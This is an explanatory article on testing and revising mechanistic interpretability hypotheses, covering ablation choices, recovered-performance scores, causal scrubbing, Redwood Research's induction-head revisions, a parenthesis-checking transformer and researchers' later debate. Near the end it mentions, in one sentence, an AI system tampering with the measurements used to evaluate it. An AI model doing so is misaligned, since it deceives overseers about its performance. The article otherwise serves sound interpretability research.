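# Revising Interpretability Hypotheses to Keep Them Faithful to the Model

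## What an interpretability hypothesis claims and what makes it faithful

An interpretability hypothesis is a testable claim about how an artificial neural network, or a part of one, produces a given behaviour. Most such hypotheses come from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research in which researchers try to recover the algorithms inside trained networks. Developers choose the architecture and training procedure, but training produces the algorithms by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights until the network does its task well. Anyone who has the weights can compute every intermediate number exactly, repeat any experiment and overwrite any internal value. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes it as a paradox that researchers can know a network's arithmetic completely yet understand little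 about why it generalises as it does.

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide interpretability work into breaking a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and checking the descriptions. When a description fails the check, researchers have to improve either the division into parts or the description. Sharkey and colleagues also criticize the field for often treating hypotheses as conclusions. First versions of a hypothesis tend to fit the model poorly. Researchers then extend the hypothesis, narrow it, combine it with another, add a term for what it leaves out, or withdraw it. To know whether the change was an improvement, they need a measure of how well the explanation fits the model.

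### The parts of a model and claims about them

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer usually contains attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately with many simple units called neurons. These parts add their results to a running total at each position, called the residual stream, and later parts take their input from it. An activation is a number or vector that a part computes on a given input. Activations change with the input, while the model's weights stay the same.

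The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

Suppose a model completes "The keys to the cabinets" with "are" rather than "is". A hypothesis about this behaviour may be a circuit, a subset of the model's parts and connections that supposedly produces it on its own, such as four attention heads and the connections between them. It may be an algorithm, such as finding the subject, determining whether it is singular or plural, and choosing the verb to match. Or it may be a label in words for a single part, such as "this neuron activates on plural nouns". A full account would give an algorithm, the circuit that carries it out, and a label for each part of the circuit.

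A hypothesis can be tested only if it is precise enough to have consequences. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post that introduced a method for testing hypotheses, defines a hypothesis as the model written out as a graph of computations, a smaller graph that a person can read, and a map from the nodes of the smaller graph to nodes of the model. In its introductory example, the model receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, part B does the same for the second, part D combines the two results, and part C doesn't matter. If so, A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) can replace its activation on (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 both exceed 3, and C's activation can come from any input. If these replacements damage performance, some part of the hypothesis is wrong. A hypothesis that permits many replacements has high specificity,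 which means it claims more and the test has more chances to refute it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In an invented example, a small language model chooses between "is" and "are" using only the last noun before the verb. It completes "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinets" with "are". A researcher proposes that the model follows the grammar-book rule of finding the subject and making the verb agree with it. This hypothesis predicts the model's choice on all of a thousand test sentences, because the two nouns in each sentence agree in number and both rules give the same verb. On "The key to the cabinets", the hypothesis predicts "is", but the model continues with "are".

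The researcher's explanation was plausible but unfaithful. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that the literature kept conflating the two. To show how this can do harm, they imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, alongside a plausible explanation unrelated to how the model made the prediction.

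An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights words in the input as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have no connection to the model's reasons.

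They drew rules for testing from this. People should not judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Tests also should not rely on the task's correct answers, because a faithful explanation has to account for the model's mistakes too. In the invented case, the mistake about the cabinets is the most informative output the researcher could get.

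Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so a determined critic will find inputs where it doesn't match the model. They proposed asking how faithful an explanation is, for which task and over which region of inputs. A single counterexample shows where a hypothesis fails, but to revise it, the researcher also has to find out how much of the behaviour it covers and whether a changed version covers more.

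### Four tests, from weak to strong

The weakest common test is whether the hypothesis predicts the model's outputs. If a computer can run the explanation, as with a list of rules, the researcher counts how often it agrees with the model. If the explanation is text, people can read it along with the input and guess what the model will do without access to the model, which is called forward simulation. Both versions rest on an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found in much of the literature, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The verb model is a counterexample to this assumption on every sentence where the nouns agree.

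Predicting a model's activations is a stricter test than predicting its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where explanation and model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which they define layer by layer. Run as an algorithm, the explanation produces an activation *s*ᵢ at layer *i*, where the model computes *x*ᵢ. The explanation is explanatorily faithful over a data distribution *D* to the extent that *s*ᵢ stays close to *x*ᵢ at every layer. Two algorithms that reach the same answer by different steps therefore differ in explanatory faithfulness.

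The word "layer" is a weakness in the definition. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that a network's layers need not match the steps of its computation, since a computation may spread over several layers. A match between predicted and actual activations is also still a correlation. The researcher with the subject hypothesis could predict that a certain neuron activates after plural subjects and be right on all thousand sentences. Sharkey and colleagues cite work on the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same directions in activation space very different meanings depending on the dataset the examples came from.

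A stronger test is to predict what should happen if the hypothesis is right and an internal value is changed, then make the change and check the result. If the verb model tracks the subject, then overwriting its first-layer activation for "author" with the one for "authors" should turn "is" into "are". The verb doesn't change, but the same operation on "book" and "books" flips it. Interchange interventions, which swap in a value from another input and compare the result with an algorithm's prediction, work this way.

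A false hypothesis can also pass intervention tests. Redwood Research describes a model that has a rule of thumb that does not always apply, and other parts that suppress the rule where it would mislead. On inputs where the rule does apply, the suppressing parts only hurt performance. A hypothesis that leaves them out therefore scores better than it should, and its author may think it fully explains the behaviour.

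The strongest test is a proof that some measure of fit cannot fall below a stated bound for any input in a given set. Compact proofs about small arithmetic networks are an example. For circuits, *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a method by Hadad and colleagues that uses formal verification to certify that a fixed circuit stays faithful under small changes to the input. *Certified Circuits* itself gives a guarantee about the stability of the circuit when the examples used to find it change. A proof establishes only what it states, so neither guarantee can replace the other.

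This order of strength applies when the tests use the same inputs. A well-chosen input can make up for a weak test. For example, testing the subject hypothesis on "The key to the cabinets" reveals its error from the model's output alone.

### Ablation

Most of the evidence about circuits comes from ablation, in which researchers replace an activation to see whether the behaviour depends on it. To test a circuit, they usually ablate everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives. They also have to choose the replacement value. Suppose a part of the model has the activations 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four inputs.

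- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to the average over a dataset, here 5.
- Resampling ablation uses the activation from another, randomly chosen input, so a 2 may become a 4, a 6 or an 8.

Neither 0 nor 5 occurs in this part. The later layers therefore receive a value they were not trained on, and performance may drop because the value is unusual rather than because information was lost. This is one reason Redwood Research prefers resampling. Another is that the claim under test is usually that the part carries no information that matters for the task, rather than that the part could be missing. Resampling uses the part's value from a random input, which preserves its usual behaviour except for its connection with the current input.

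Zero ablation removes everything a part contributes, while mean and resampling ablation leave whatever is constant across the dataset. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show why this matters using a tiny transformer compiled from a written program, so its algorithm was known in advance. At each position, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are an "x". One connection matters only because it carries the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection is therefore necessary under zero ablation, but resampling replaces it with the same positions, so it can be removed without changing the output. An earlier study had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the truth, searched for it with algorithms that resample, and reported that the algorithms fell short. When Miller and colleagues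 used the same type of ablation for the reference circuit and the search, and had every algorithm ablate single connections, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

What a circuit explains therefore depends partly on the ablation, so researchers need to report both. Miller and colleagues list six choices, including whether to ablate whole parts or single connections and at which token positions, and found that seven well-known studies had each chosen differently. Li and Janson (2024) have since proposed another method in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, and they report that it has theoretical and empirical advantages for measuring how important a part is. Even if a new method measures importance better, researchers still have to decide whether carrying positions belongs to the task.

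### Recovered performance

Researchers quantify the outcome by comparing the losses of three models: the full model, a baseline with the relevant computation destroyed, and a version that keeps only what the hypothesis specifies.

recovered performance = (ablated loss − loss under the hypothesis) / (ablated loss − full model's loss)

Suppose the full model has a loss of 2.0 and the ablated baseline has a loss of 5.0. If the loss under the hypothesis is 2.6, the hypothesis recovers (5.0 − 2.6) / (5.0 − 2.0) = 0.8, or 80%. A loss of 5.6 would give −20%, and 1.7 would give 110%. A score above 100% means that the reduced model differs from the full one by doing the task better, perhaps because the hypothesis left out something that hurt the full model's performance.

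The percentage recovered depends on the baseline as well as the hypothesis. If a weaker ablation raises the loss only to 3.5, the same loss of 2.6 counts as a recovery of (3.5 − 2.6) / (3.5 − 2.0), or 60%. Percentages from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same ablation.

Averages also hide how poorly a hypothesis fits individual inputs. A hypothesis that recovers 180% on one input and 20% on another recovers 100% on average but fits neither. Miller and colleagues found a similar problem in a well-known circuit for choosing the right name in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The circuit's published score was 87%, measured by the difference between two output scores instead of the loss. The score rose substantially when they ablated connections instead of whole parts, in one version to a median well above 100%, and fell when they ablated at every token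 position. Even with the method held fixed, scores varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. They recommend reporting the worst case alongside the average.

### Between an empty claim and a copy of the model

A hypothesis can easily score well on the replacement test without being informative. The hypothesis "the output depends on the input in some way" rules out no behaviour. A complete copy of the network matches every output and activation, but the reader learns nothing from it. Both pass the test because neither permits a replacement that could lower the score.

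Between these extremes, the score tends to fall as the claims become more definite. Redwood Research tested three claims about a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The first named the three attention heads that pass the important information to the output, and the other two specified what those heads compute and from what. The first and second claims together recovered 88% of performance, the first and third 84%, and all three 72%. The 88% version scores highest partly because it leaves one head's workings unspecified. The combined hypothesis is more informative, and its shortfall shows that it omits some pathway or describes some feature slightly inaccurately. A revision can raise the score by correcting an error or by withdrawing a claim, and we can't tell which from the percentage alone.

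Gauderis and colleagues put both considerations into one equation, taken from the theory of data compression. Think of someone who has to communicate a model's behaviour to another person in as few bits as possible, by sending an explanation followed by whatever corrections the explanation needs:

L(model) = L(explanation) + L(model | explanation)

L stands for length in bits. The first term on the right is the complexity of the explanation. The second is the length of the corrections it needs, which is shorter for a more faithful explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-sentence description takes 50 bits and needs 9,000 bits of corrections, an algorithm takes 600 and needs 400, and a copy of the model takes 10,000 and needs none. Gauderis and colleagues have the user set a minimum for faithfulness and then choose the least complex explanation that meets it, rather than minimising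 the sum. If the user allows 500 bits of corrections, they would choose the algorithm. If the user allows only 100, only the copy qualifies until someone finds a better algorithm.

They add a condition to rule out empty explanations. Calling a component "a mathematical function" is true but uninformative, so an explanation must be detailed enough to reconstruct, within a tolerance, what each component it covers does, and not just the overall output. The complexity term is harder to define, because how simple an explanation is depends on who reads it. They replace it with a quantity they can bound, which combines how much it takes to describe the parts and wiring with how much it takes to interpret the parts. They grant that a more compact description can be harder to understand. The threshold is also a choice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that someone who wants guarantees about a safety-critical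 system needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly.

A circuit's size is a crude proxy for its complexity. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to search for circuits, compares circuits at matched faithfulness and counts the smaller one as better. It also replaces the circuit with a random set of connections of the same size. If the random set scored as well, the score would reflect how much of the model the circuit kept rather than which parts. The scoring procedure can also keep more of the model than the hypothesis specifies. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a standard procedure that preserves all of a part's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any of them. An incomplete circuit then looks nearly faithful because the procedure preserves connections that the circuit leaves out.

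Size and score together may still not identify the mechanism. In a comparison of six discovery algorithms on the name-choosing task in GPT-2 small, *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports a circuit with a perfect faithfulness score of 1.000 that contained none of the attention heads in the accepted circuit. Another circuit contained two thirds of those heads and scored 0.217. However, the test used zero ablation, whereas the researchers who found the accepted circuit had used mean ablation. By Miller and colleagues' argument, the perfect-scoring circuit and the accepted one may therefore be answers to somewhat different questions. The result does show that researchers cannot use a faithfulness score alone to determine which of several equally good circuits is the one people have already understood.

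### Why a revised hypothesis needs fresh inputs

Revision makes the problem worse, because researchers look at the inputs where a hypothesis failed, then add a head, drop a condition or reword a label until the score on those inputs rises. Some of the rise may be luck. Suppose a researcher tries ten revisions, each of which truly recovers 80%, and measures each with an independent random error of about 3 percentage points. The best of the ten will on average show nearly 85%, even though its true recovery is still 80%. The researcher can detect this only by testing it on inputs that played no part in the choice.

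Automated searches for circuits make many more than ten attempts. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested their results by running each method with 30 random seeds per task, using 100 prompts per seed to find a circuit and separate prompts to evaluate it. Faithfulness scores were sometimes higher for the circuit that did worse on the held-out prompts, even between circuits of equal size from the same method. For one method under zero ablation, choosing the higher-scoring circuit in such cases reduced held-out performance by 11.75 percentage points on average. That average covers only the pairs that the score ranked incorrectly, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

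Circuits can also be unstable: *Certified Circuits* notes that replacing the examples with others that have the same meaning can produce a substantially different circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which studied the Pythia family of language models, the share of connections common to the compared circuits fell from 73.7% in a model with 70 million weights to 27.2% in one with 1.4 billion. More reassuringly, circuits found on one draw of inputs worked almost equally well on another, with ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. If that holds generally, a researcher can trust such a circuit to reproduce the behaviour on similar inputs, but should be much more cautious about concluding that its particular connections are *the* mechanism.

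Testing a hypothesis on fresh inputs of the same kind guards against luck, but not against a coincidence that runs through the whole dataset. Redwood Research acknowledges that its method cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, because both permit the same replacements. For the verb model, ten thousand more sentences with matching nouns would not refute the subject hypothesis, but a handful like "The key to the cabinets" would. A researcher who then changes "the subject" to "the last noun" needs other sentences to test the new version, because that handful prompted the change. Preferably, these would be sentences where the last noun and another candidate, such as the first noun or the most frequent noun, call for different verbs.

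## An explanation of induction heads, revised four times

An induction head is an attention head that continues repetitions. If token B came after token A earlier in a text, and A has just appeared again, the head makes B more likely as the next token. For example, a model may receive the name "Dursley" as three tokens, " D", "urs" and "ley". If a passage mentions Mr. Dursley and later reads "Mrs. Durs", an induction head attends to the "ley" that came after the earlier "urs" and raises the probability that "ley" comes next.

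Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised word pairs don't help. They also propose that a looser version, which matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, accounts for most of what large models learn from their context. They rate the evidence for this as strong and causal in small models without MLPs, but only medium and correlational in large models.

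The standard account of the mechanism depends on how attention works. An attention head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at every position up to and including the current one. The better a position's key matches the query, the more attention that position receives. The head outputs an average of the values, weighted by attention.

According to the standard account, two heads in different layers work together. A previous-token head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of the first "ley" also records that "urs" came before it. In the second layer, the induction head's query at the latest "urs" matches that record, and the head copies "ley" to the output. The account therefore claims that the induction head's queries come only from the current token, its keys only from the previous-token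 head, and its values only from the attended token.

In 2022, Redwood Research tested these claims with causal scrubbing on a transformer with two layers, eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs.

### How causal scrubbing works

In causal scrubbing, a hypothesis maps a small, readable graph onto the model, which implies that some activations are interchangeable. The algorithm makes as many of the permitted replacements as it can in a single run, then checks whether the model still performs as well.

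In Redwood Research's example with three numbers, the right answer is "yes" if the first or the second exceeds 3. Parts A and B supposedly check one number each, D combines the checks, and C is irrelevant. The algorithm works backwards from the output. With numbers chosen for illustration, one run might go like this:

1. Draw a reference input, say (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "yes".
2. D should carry only this "yes", so draw another input with the same answer, say (8, 0, 4), to stand in for the reference.
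3. On (8, 0, 4), A's check succeeds and B's fails. For A, draw an input whose first number exceeds 3, say (9, 5, 1). For B, draw one whose second number does not, say (1, 2, 6).
4. A should depend only on the first number, so keep the 9 and take the other two numbers from a random input. A might then run on (9, 7, 3). In the same way, B keeps its 2 and might run on (4, 2, 0).
5. C should not matter, so run it on a random input, say (0, 3, 9).
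6. Feed the three activations into D, compute the model's output and score it against the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

If the hypothesis is right, the model should still output "yes", even though none of the numbers in the reference input were carried over. Suppose A actually checks whether the first number exceeds 4. Eventually, step 3 will draw an input for A that begins with a 4. A's check then fails, B's check fails too, and the model outputs "no". Over many runs, such errors raise the average loss.

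Unimportant parts that feed the same node all take their activations from one random input. Otherwise, the result would depend on whether the researcher drew a layer's heads as one node or eight. In an appendix, Redwood Research prove that each node of the readable graph still receives its inputs in the same combinations and proportions as on ordinary data. Subject to that constraint, the replacements are as random as possible.

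The test checks which inputs are interchangeable for A, but not how A encodes the result of its check, so it is weaker than the hypothesis in that respect. The score would be the same whether A's activation was high for small numbers and low for large ones, or the reverse.

### Why the replacements come from other inputs

The researchers could have overwritten the unimportant parts with zeros or averages, but such values may never occur in the model. They can also hide a part that matters, as the Redwood Research appendix describes. Developers sometimes train a network with dropout, which switches parts of it off at random. The model may then learn to use a backup module whenever the main one outputs zero. If a researcher sets the main module to zero, the backup takes over, performance barely falls, and the main module looks irrelevant. Substituting an activation from another input doesn't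 trigger the backup, so the model uses the wrong information and performance drops, which shows that the main module matters.

Averages can also make an irrelevant module look important. Suppose a model predicts a quantity, and fixing one module's output at its average raises all the predictions. This ablation worsens the score on data where the predictions were too high and improves it where they were too low. Neither result shows whether the module carries useful information about the input.

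### From 35% to 86%

The team identified two induction heads in the second layer and one previous-token head in the first by looking at where the heads attended. They kept passages of web text ending in a token after which repetition often predicts the next token better than the usual frequency of word pairs does. They did not check whether repetition helped in each passage, because they also wanted to explain how the model decides when to use induction.

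On these passages, the full model had a loss of 0.160. When the induction heads received an unrelated passage and the rest of the model received the right one, the loss rose to 0.213. The team measured how much of this 0.053 difference each hypothesis recovered. For example, a hypothesis that recovers 35% has a loss of about 0.194.

They tested the three claims of the standard account separately before combining them. To test the queries, they gave the induction heads first-layer outputs from the unrelated passage, so the queries could use only the current token. This recovered 51%. Doing the same for the values recovered 90%. For the keys, they kept only what the previous-token head copied from the token immediately before, and took the head's attention pattern from the unrelated passage. This recovered 79%. All three restrictions together recovered 35%.

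The result did not surprise the researchers. They had asked some of the people behind the standard account to guess how the experiment would turn out, and the guesses were roughly right. The people who knew the account best seem to have already considered it a simplification, but nobody had measured how much it left out.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
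| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Revision 1: average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Revision 2: last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Revision 3: four first-layer heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Revision 4: error term for three of those heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

**Revision 1** added the other first-layer heads. Many attention heads attend partly to the current token, which changes that token's representation in a predictable way. The induction heads were trained on these changed representations, so removing the changes disrupts them. The team therefore let the induction heads receive what all the first-layer heads typically add, but still took those heads' attention patterns from the unrelated passage, so any information in how they adjust their attention to the actual passage was still lost. Recovery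 rose to 62%, and the revised hypothesis almost fully explained the values.

In **Revision 2**, the team let the queries and keys use the current token and the two before it, which raised recovery to 76%. In the Dursley example, " D" and "urs" both match the earlier mention of the name, and a two-token match is better evidence of a repetition than a one-token match. The team tried other sets of positions, and this was the smallest that captured nearly all of the effect.

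**Revision 3** dealt with a problem that the replacements had created. Three first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. At the last " Democratic" in a passage, for instance, one of them attended to every place the token had appeared. In the first layer, copies of a token supply the same value, so the head's output is the same whichever copies it attends to. But with attention weights from another passage, the head attends to the wrong places and its output changes. The previous-token head also occasionally departs from its usual behaviour, which adds noise. The team exempted these four heads from all replacements when computing queries and keys, and recovery rose to 91%.

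Exempting four heads improved the score partly by removing claims from the hypothesis. A hypothesis that leaves those heads intact does not explain what they do, and it would score just as well if they did something quite different.

**Revision 4** replaced part of the exemption with a claim. The researchers wrote the output of each of the three copy-finding heads as a sum:

actual output = output if the head attended only to the current token + error term

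The team kept the first part and took the error term from the unrelated passage. This amounts to claiming that, for the queries, these heads would work just as well if they attended only to the current token. The claim is nearly right, since the queries alone still recovered 97%, one point less than with the heads left intact. For the keys, the team went back to the treatment in revision 2, which probably caused most of the fall from 91% to 86%.

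The researchers preferred the 86% version to the 91% version because it is more specific. It permits more replacements and describes some of what the heads do. They later added a rule for the previous-token head, whose attention is unusual after "a", "an" and certain quotation marks, and at "to" and full stops. The rule sorted positions into typical and atypical ones and allowed swaps of attention only within each group. It raised the recovery for the keys from 91% to 94% and the total to 89%. They knew the rule was partly false, because the head does different things in different atypical cases, but it was more accurate than assuming that the head always behaves typically.

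The team scored every version on the same passages, each paired with the same unrelated passage. This makes the versions easy to compare, but the last few points of improvement may not fully carry over to new text. The rise from 35% to 86% is unlikely to be luck. The result also applies only to the selected tokens, and recovery was lower when the team measured the loss on all tokens.

### The parenthesis checker and the constant guess

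Redwood Research also tested a three-layer transformer that checks whether strings of up to 40 parentheses are balanced. A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing parentheses and, when read from right to left, never has more opening than closing ones at any point. The team believed that two heads compared the numbers and a third checked the nesting.

This hypothesis recovered 88%. The score rose to 93% when the team added that the two counting heads also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis. The string ")(()" has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but fails that check.

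Adding more detail then lowered the score to the 88%, 84% and 72% reported earlier. The 84% version, which specifies how the nesting head uses each position, scored only 77% until the team corrected the description of an earlier head that feeds into it. The final, 72% version includes all the details. A single run of it combines activations from as many as 51 different inputs, so small inaccuracies have many chances to lower the score.

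One of the researchers later pointed out that the 72% was less impressive than it sounded. The final version had a loss of 1.22. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, and a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of

−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) = 0.573

By the team's formula, this constant guess would recover about 87%. The percentages are so high because the baseline compares the model's outputs with shuffled labels. The model usually gives one answer a very high probability, and after shuffling that answer is often wrong, so the loss is 4.30. Redwood Research chose this baseline because they wanted to explain the model's particular outputs, and someone with no explanation would have to treat those outputs as unrelated to the inputs.

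The researcher who made the comparison still thought the explanation was meaningful. During causal scrubbing, the model still assigns very high probabilities to its predictions, so each error adds a lot to the loss, and rescaling the outputs would probably bring the loss well below that of the constant guess. Tao Lin, who had written the team's software, replied that they shouldn't expect anyone else to care about such numbers without extensive justification.

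The hypothesis looks better when judged by accuracy. The final version classified 82% of strings correctly, whereas always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time, so the hypothesis captures something about how the model tells the strings apart. But the 72% doesn't mean that the model is 72% understood, and it can't be compared with the induction percentages, which use a different baseline.

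### False hypotheses that pass

The parenthesis checker shows how easily a hypothesis can pass by naming a feature that only correlates with the one the model uses. The researchers acknowledged that they could not tell from the 88% result that the counting claim was incomplete. They found the missing check through an earlier analysis of the heads' outputs, in which strings that began with a closing parenthesis stood out.

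More data helps only if it separates the two features, and sometimes no such data exists. Redwood Research's example is a hypothesis about texts with a certain first name at three exact positions and a certain surname at three others. The web probably contains only one such text, so the algorithm has nothing to swap it with.

Errors can also cancel. For example, a program that should add up a list of numbers, the last of which is 1 or −1, might always give a total that is 2 too high. Under the false hypothesis that the program ignores the last number, the algorithm can replace that number with 1 or −1 at random. Half of the time, the replacement is the same number and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time, −1 replaces 1 and the error falls to 0. In the remaining quarter, 1 replaces −1 and the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100%.

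The problem is obvious from the errors on individual lists. Redwood Research nevertheless chose to compare averages, because a model's individual outputs are partly noise. A hypothesis that had to match each output would need to explain the noise too, even for a network with random weights that does nothing of interest.

A hypothesis also scores too well if it leaves out parts of the model that suppress the behaviour, such as the negative heads in GPT-2 small's name-choosing circuit.

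Taking related activations from different inputs can have a similar effect, because independent errors partly average out. When the team divided the input to the nesting head into four parts and drew each from a different string, recovery rose from 77% to 84%, even though making the hypothesis more specific should have lowered the score or left it unchanged. The researchers decided that the improvement was not genuine. Some strings contained a signal of imbalance that the hypothesis did not include, and mixing the parts had diluted it.

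In the most extreme case, the replacements supply the right answers. Redwood Research imagine a game in which a model is asked for the last bit of a scrambled number that it can't unscramble. In easy rounds, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" always scores 0. The model's best policy is to guess in easy rounds and say "I don't know" in hard ones, which earns 0.25 points on average if both kinds are equally common.

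One false hypothesis is that the model gives its usual guess in easy rounds and the correct answer in hard ones. Under this hypothesis, a hard round whose answer is 1 is interchangeable with an easy round in which the model guesses 1, so half of the replacements for that hard round are easy rounds that happen to produce the correct answer. The average score rises to about 2.6 points, although the model has no information about the answers. A score so far above the original would make a researcher suspicious, but a smaller increase could offset a real error and make the total look right.

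### Letting an adversary add detail

Redwood Research proposes to catch such hypotheses by letting an adversary make them more specific. The adversary, who could be a person or a program, suggests a second hypothesis. The algorithm then makes a replacement only if both hypotheses permit it. If the score changes a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important. The researchers credit the idea largely to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on formal explanations of neural networks.

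In the guessing game, the adversary would point out that the kind of round matters. Hard rounds could then be replaced only by other hard rounds, the model would output "I don't know" again, and the average would fall from 2.6 to 0.25 points. For the parenthesis checker, the adversary could require all four parts to come from the same string, which would return the score to 77%. The mistake about the arithmetic program would be harder to catch this way. If the adversary says that the last number matters, the joined hypothesis also has an average error of 2, so the score doesn't change. Finding that mistake requires looking at individual inputs or searching for the single most damaging replacement.

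The researchers had not solved other problems with the remedy. Causal scrubbing lets people rewrite the model's computation in any equivalent form, and the adversary may choose a form that cannot be combined with the original one. They also did not know how to reward specific explanations, or how to keep the result readable once an adversary had added every detail that mattered. They suspected that no efficient method could reject all false explanations.

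### What the percentages were worth

A few months after the work appeared, Buck Shlegeris, one of its eight listed authors, commented on Redwood Research's post that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret the numbers. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it had scored 95%. The team's scores were much lower, and he thought the explanations might be good enough for AI safety work or might be too incomplete to be useful. He suggested using the score to search for explanations, then judging them by what people could do with them, such as finding inputs that fool the model.

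Shlegeris went further in a dialogue published in December 2023, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). He said that induction heads don't exist, if the term means heads that are well explained by the hypothesis that they do induction. He estimated that replacing a so-called induction head with a program for strict induction would recover perhaps 10–20% of what the head contributes. Ryan Greenblatt, also an author of causal scrubbing, thought this was about right given their results.

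Neel Nanda, who had worked on the standard account, said the original analysis had shown that induction was one of the things these heads do, not the only one. He thought it mattered more that the same pattern turned up in many models, and that some heads were clearly involved in it while others were not. This was much more structure than he would expect from an incomprehensible network. The two positions are largely compatible. Olsson and colleagues had defined induction heads by what they do on repeated random text, so a head can meet that definition even if its mechanism on ordinary text is considerably messier.

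They disagreed more about how complete an explanation has to be. Shlegeris pointed out that a small, old model such as GPT-2 small achieves most of GPT-4's improvement over an ablated model, so an explanation could recover a high percentage of a strong model's performance without covering anything that makes it strong. Greenblatt estimated that explanations of large models would need to recover about 99% of performance. Nanda doubted that anyone could reach this. He thought that models contain many small rules that interact in complicated ways, and that any ablation disturbs them somewhat, so part of the shortfall may come from the ablation itself. Shlegeris replied that a shortfall could just as well mean the explanation was wrong.

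In a later review of causal scrubbing, Shlegeris called its measure of faithfulness by far the most reasonable one available. He considered the negative results its main contribution, and said they had led the team to give up interpretability research a few months later. He thought nobody had yet produced very faithful explanations of models beyond toy size, and he did not expect anyone ever would. He therefore no longer considered it very important to measure faithfulness, and he wished that he and his colleagues had never tried to produce faithful explanations. He recommended judging research on model internals by its results on practical tasks, such as detecting when an AI system has tampered with the measurements used to evaluate it.

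In a reply to the review, one researcher agreed that few people had used causal scrubbing partly because it kept giving poor scores, but objected that there had been more follow-up work than Shlegeris suggested. The researcher had applied a version of the test to explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic, and the explanations had scored well. This supports the method more than it contradicts Shlegeris, who had made an exception for toy models. It shows that the test can give good explanations good scores, which makes the poor scores for induction more credible.

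Thomas Kwa, another commenter, asked whether the pessimism extended to circuits without labels, where researchers identify which parts of a model perform a task but do not say what each part computes. He was told that Shlegeris had meant explanations that people can fully understand, and that the prospects for unlabelled circuits would depend on the model and on how small the circuit had to be. Rohin Shah reported in the comments on the dialogue that researchers do not reach 99% with circuits either, even on parts of a model's behaviour, while keeping the circuit meaningfully small.

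John Wentworth argued there that researchers can make progress without a complete explanation. If they can show that a small set of variables almost fully determines some other part of the model, they can rule out everything else as an influence on it. The induction experiments produced a result of this type. Two of the four revisions concern which information reaches the induction heads, and the values depend almost entirely on the attended token and what the first-layer heads typically add to it. At 97%, that finding comes close to the precision Wentworth asked for. The full account of the same heads remained at 86%, or 89% with the extra rule, even though the model has only two layers.

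## The circuit for picking the right name in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and an MLP, whereas the model in the induction experiments had two layers and no MLPs. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), another team at Redwood Research, looked for the parts of GPT-2 small responsible for one narrow behaviour. They gave the model unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object of "gave".

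The team built its sentences from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. It scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before turning the scores into probabilities. The logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. At that difference, the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John".

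GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences. This measure is lenient because it ignores every other token, and the right name's average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the task, possibly because it counted an answer as correct only when the right name was more probable than every other token.

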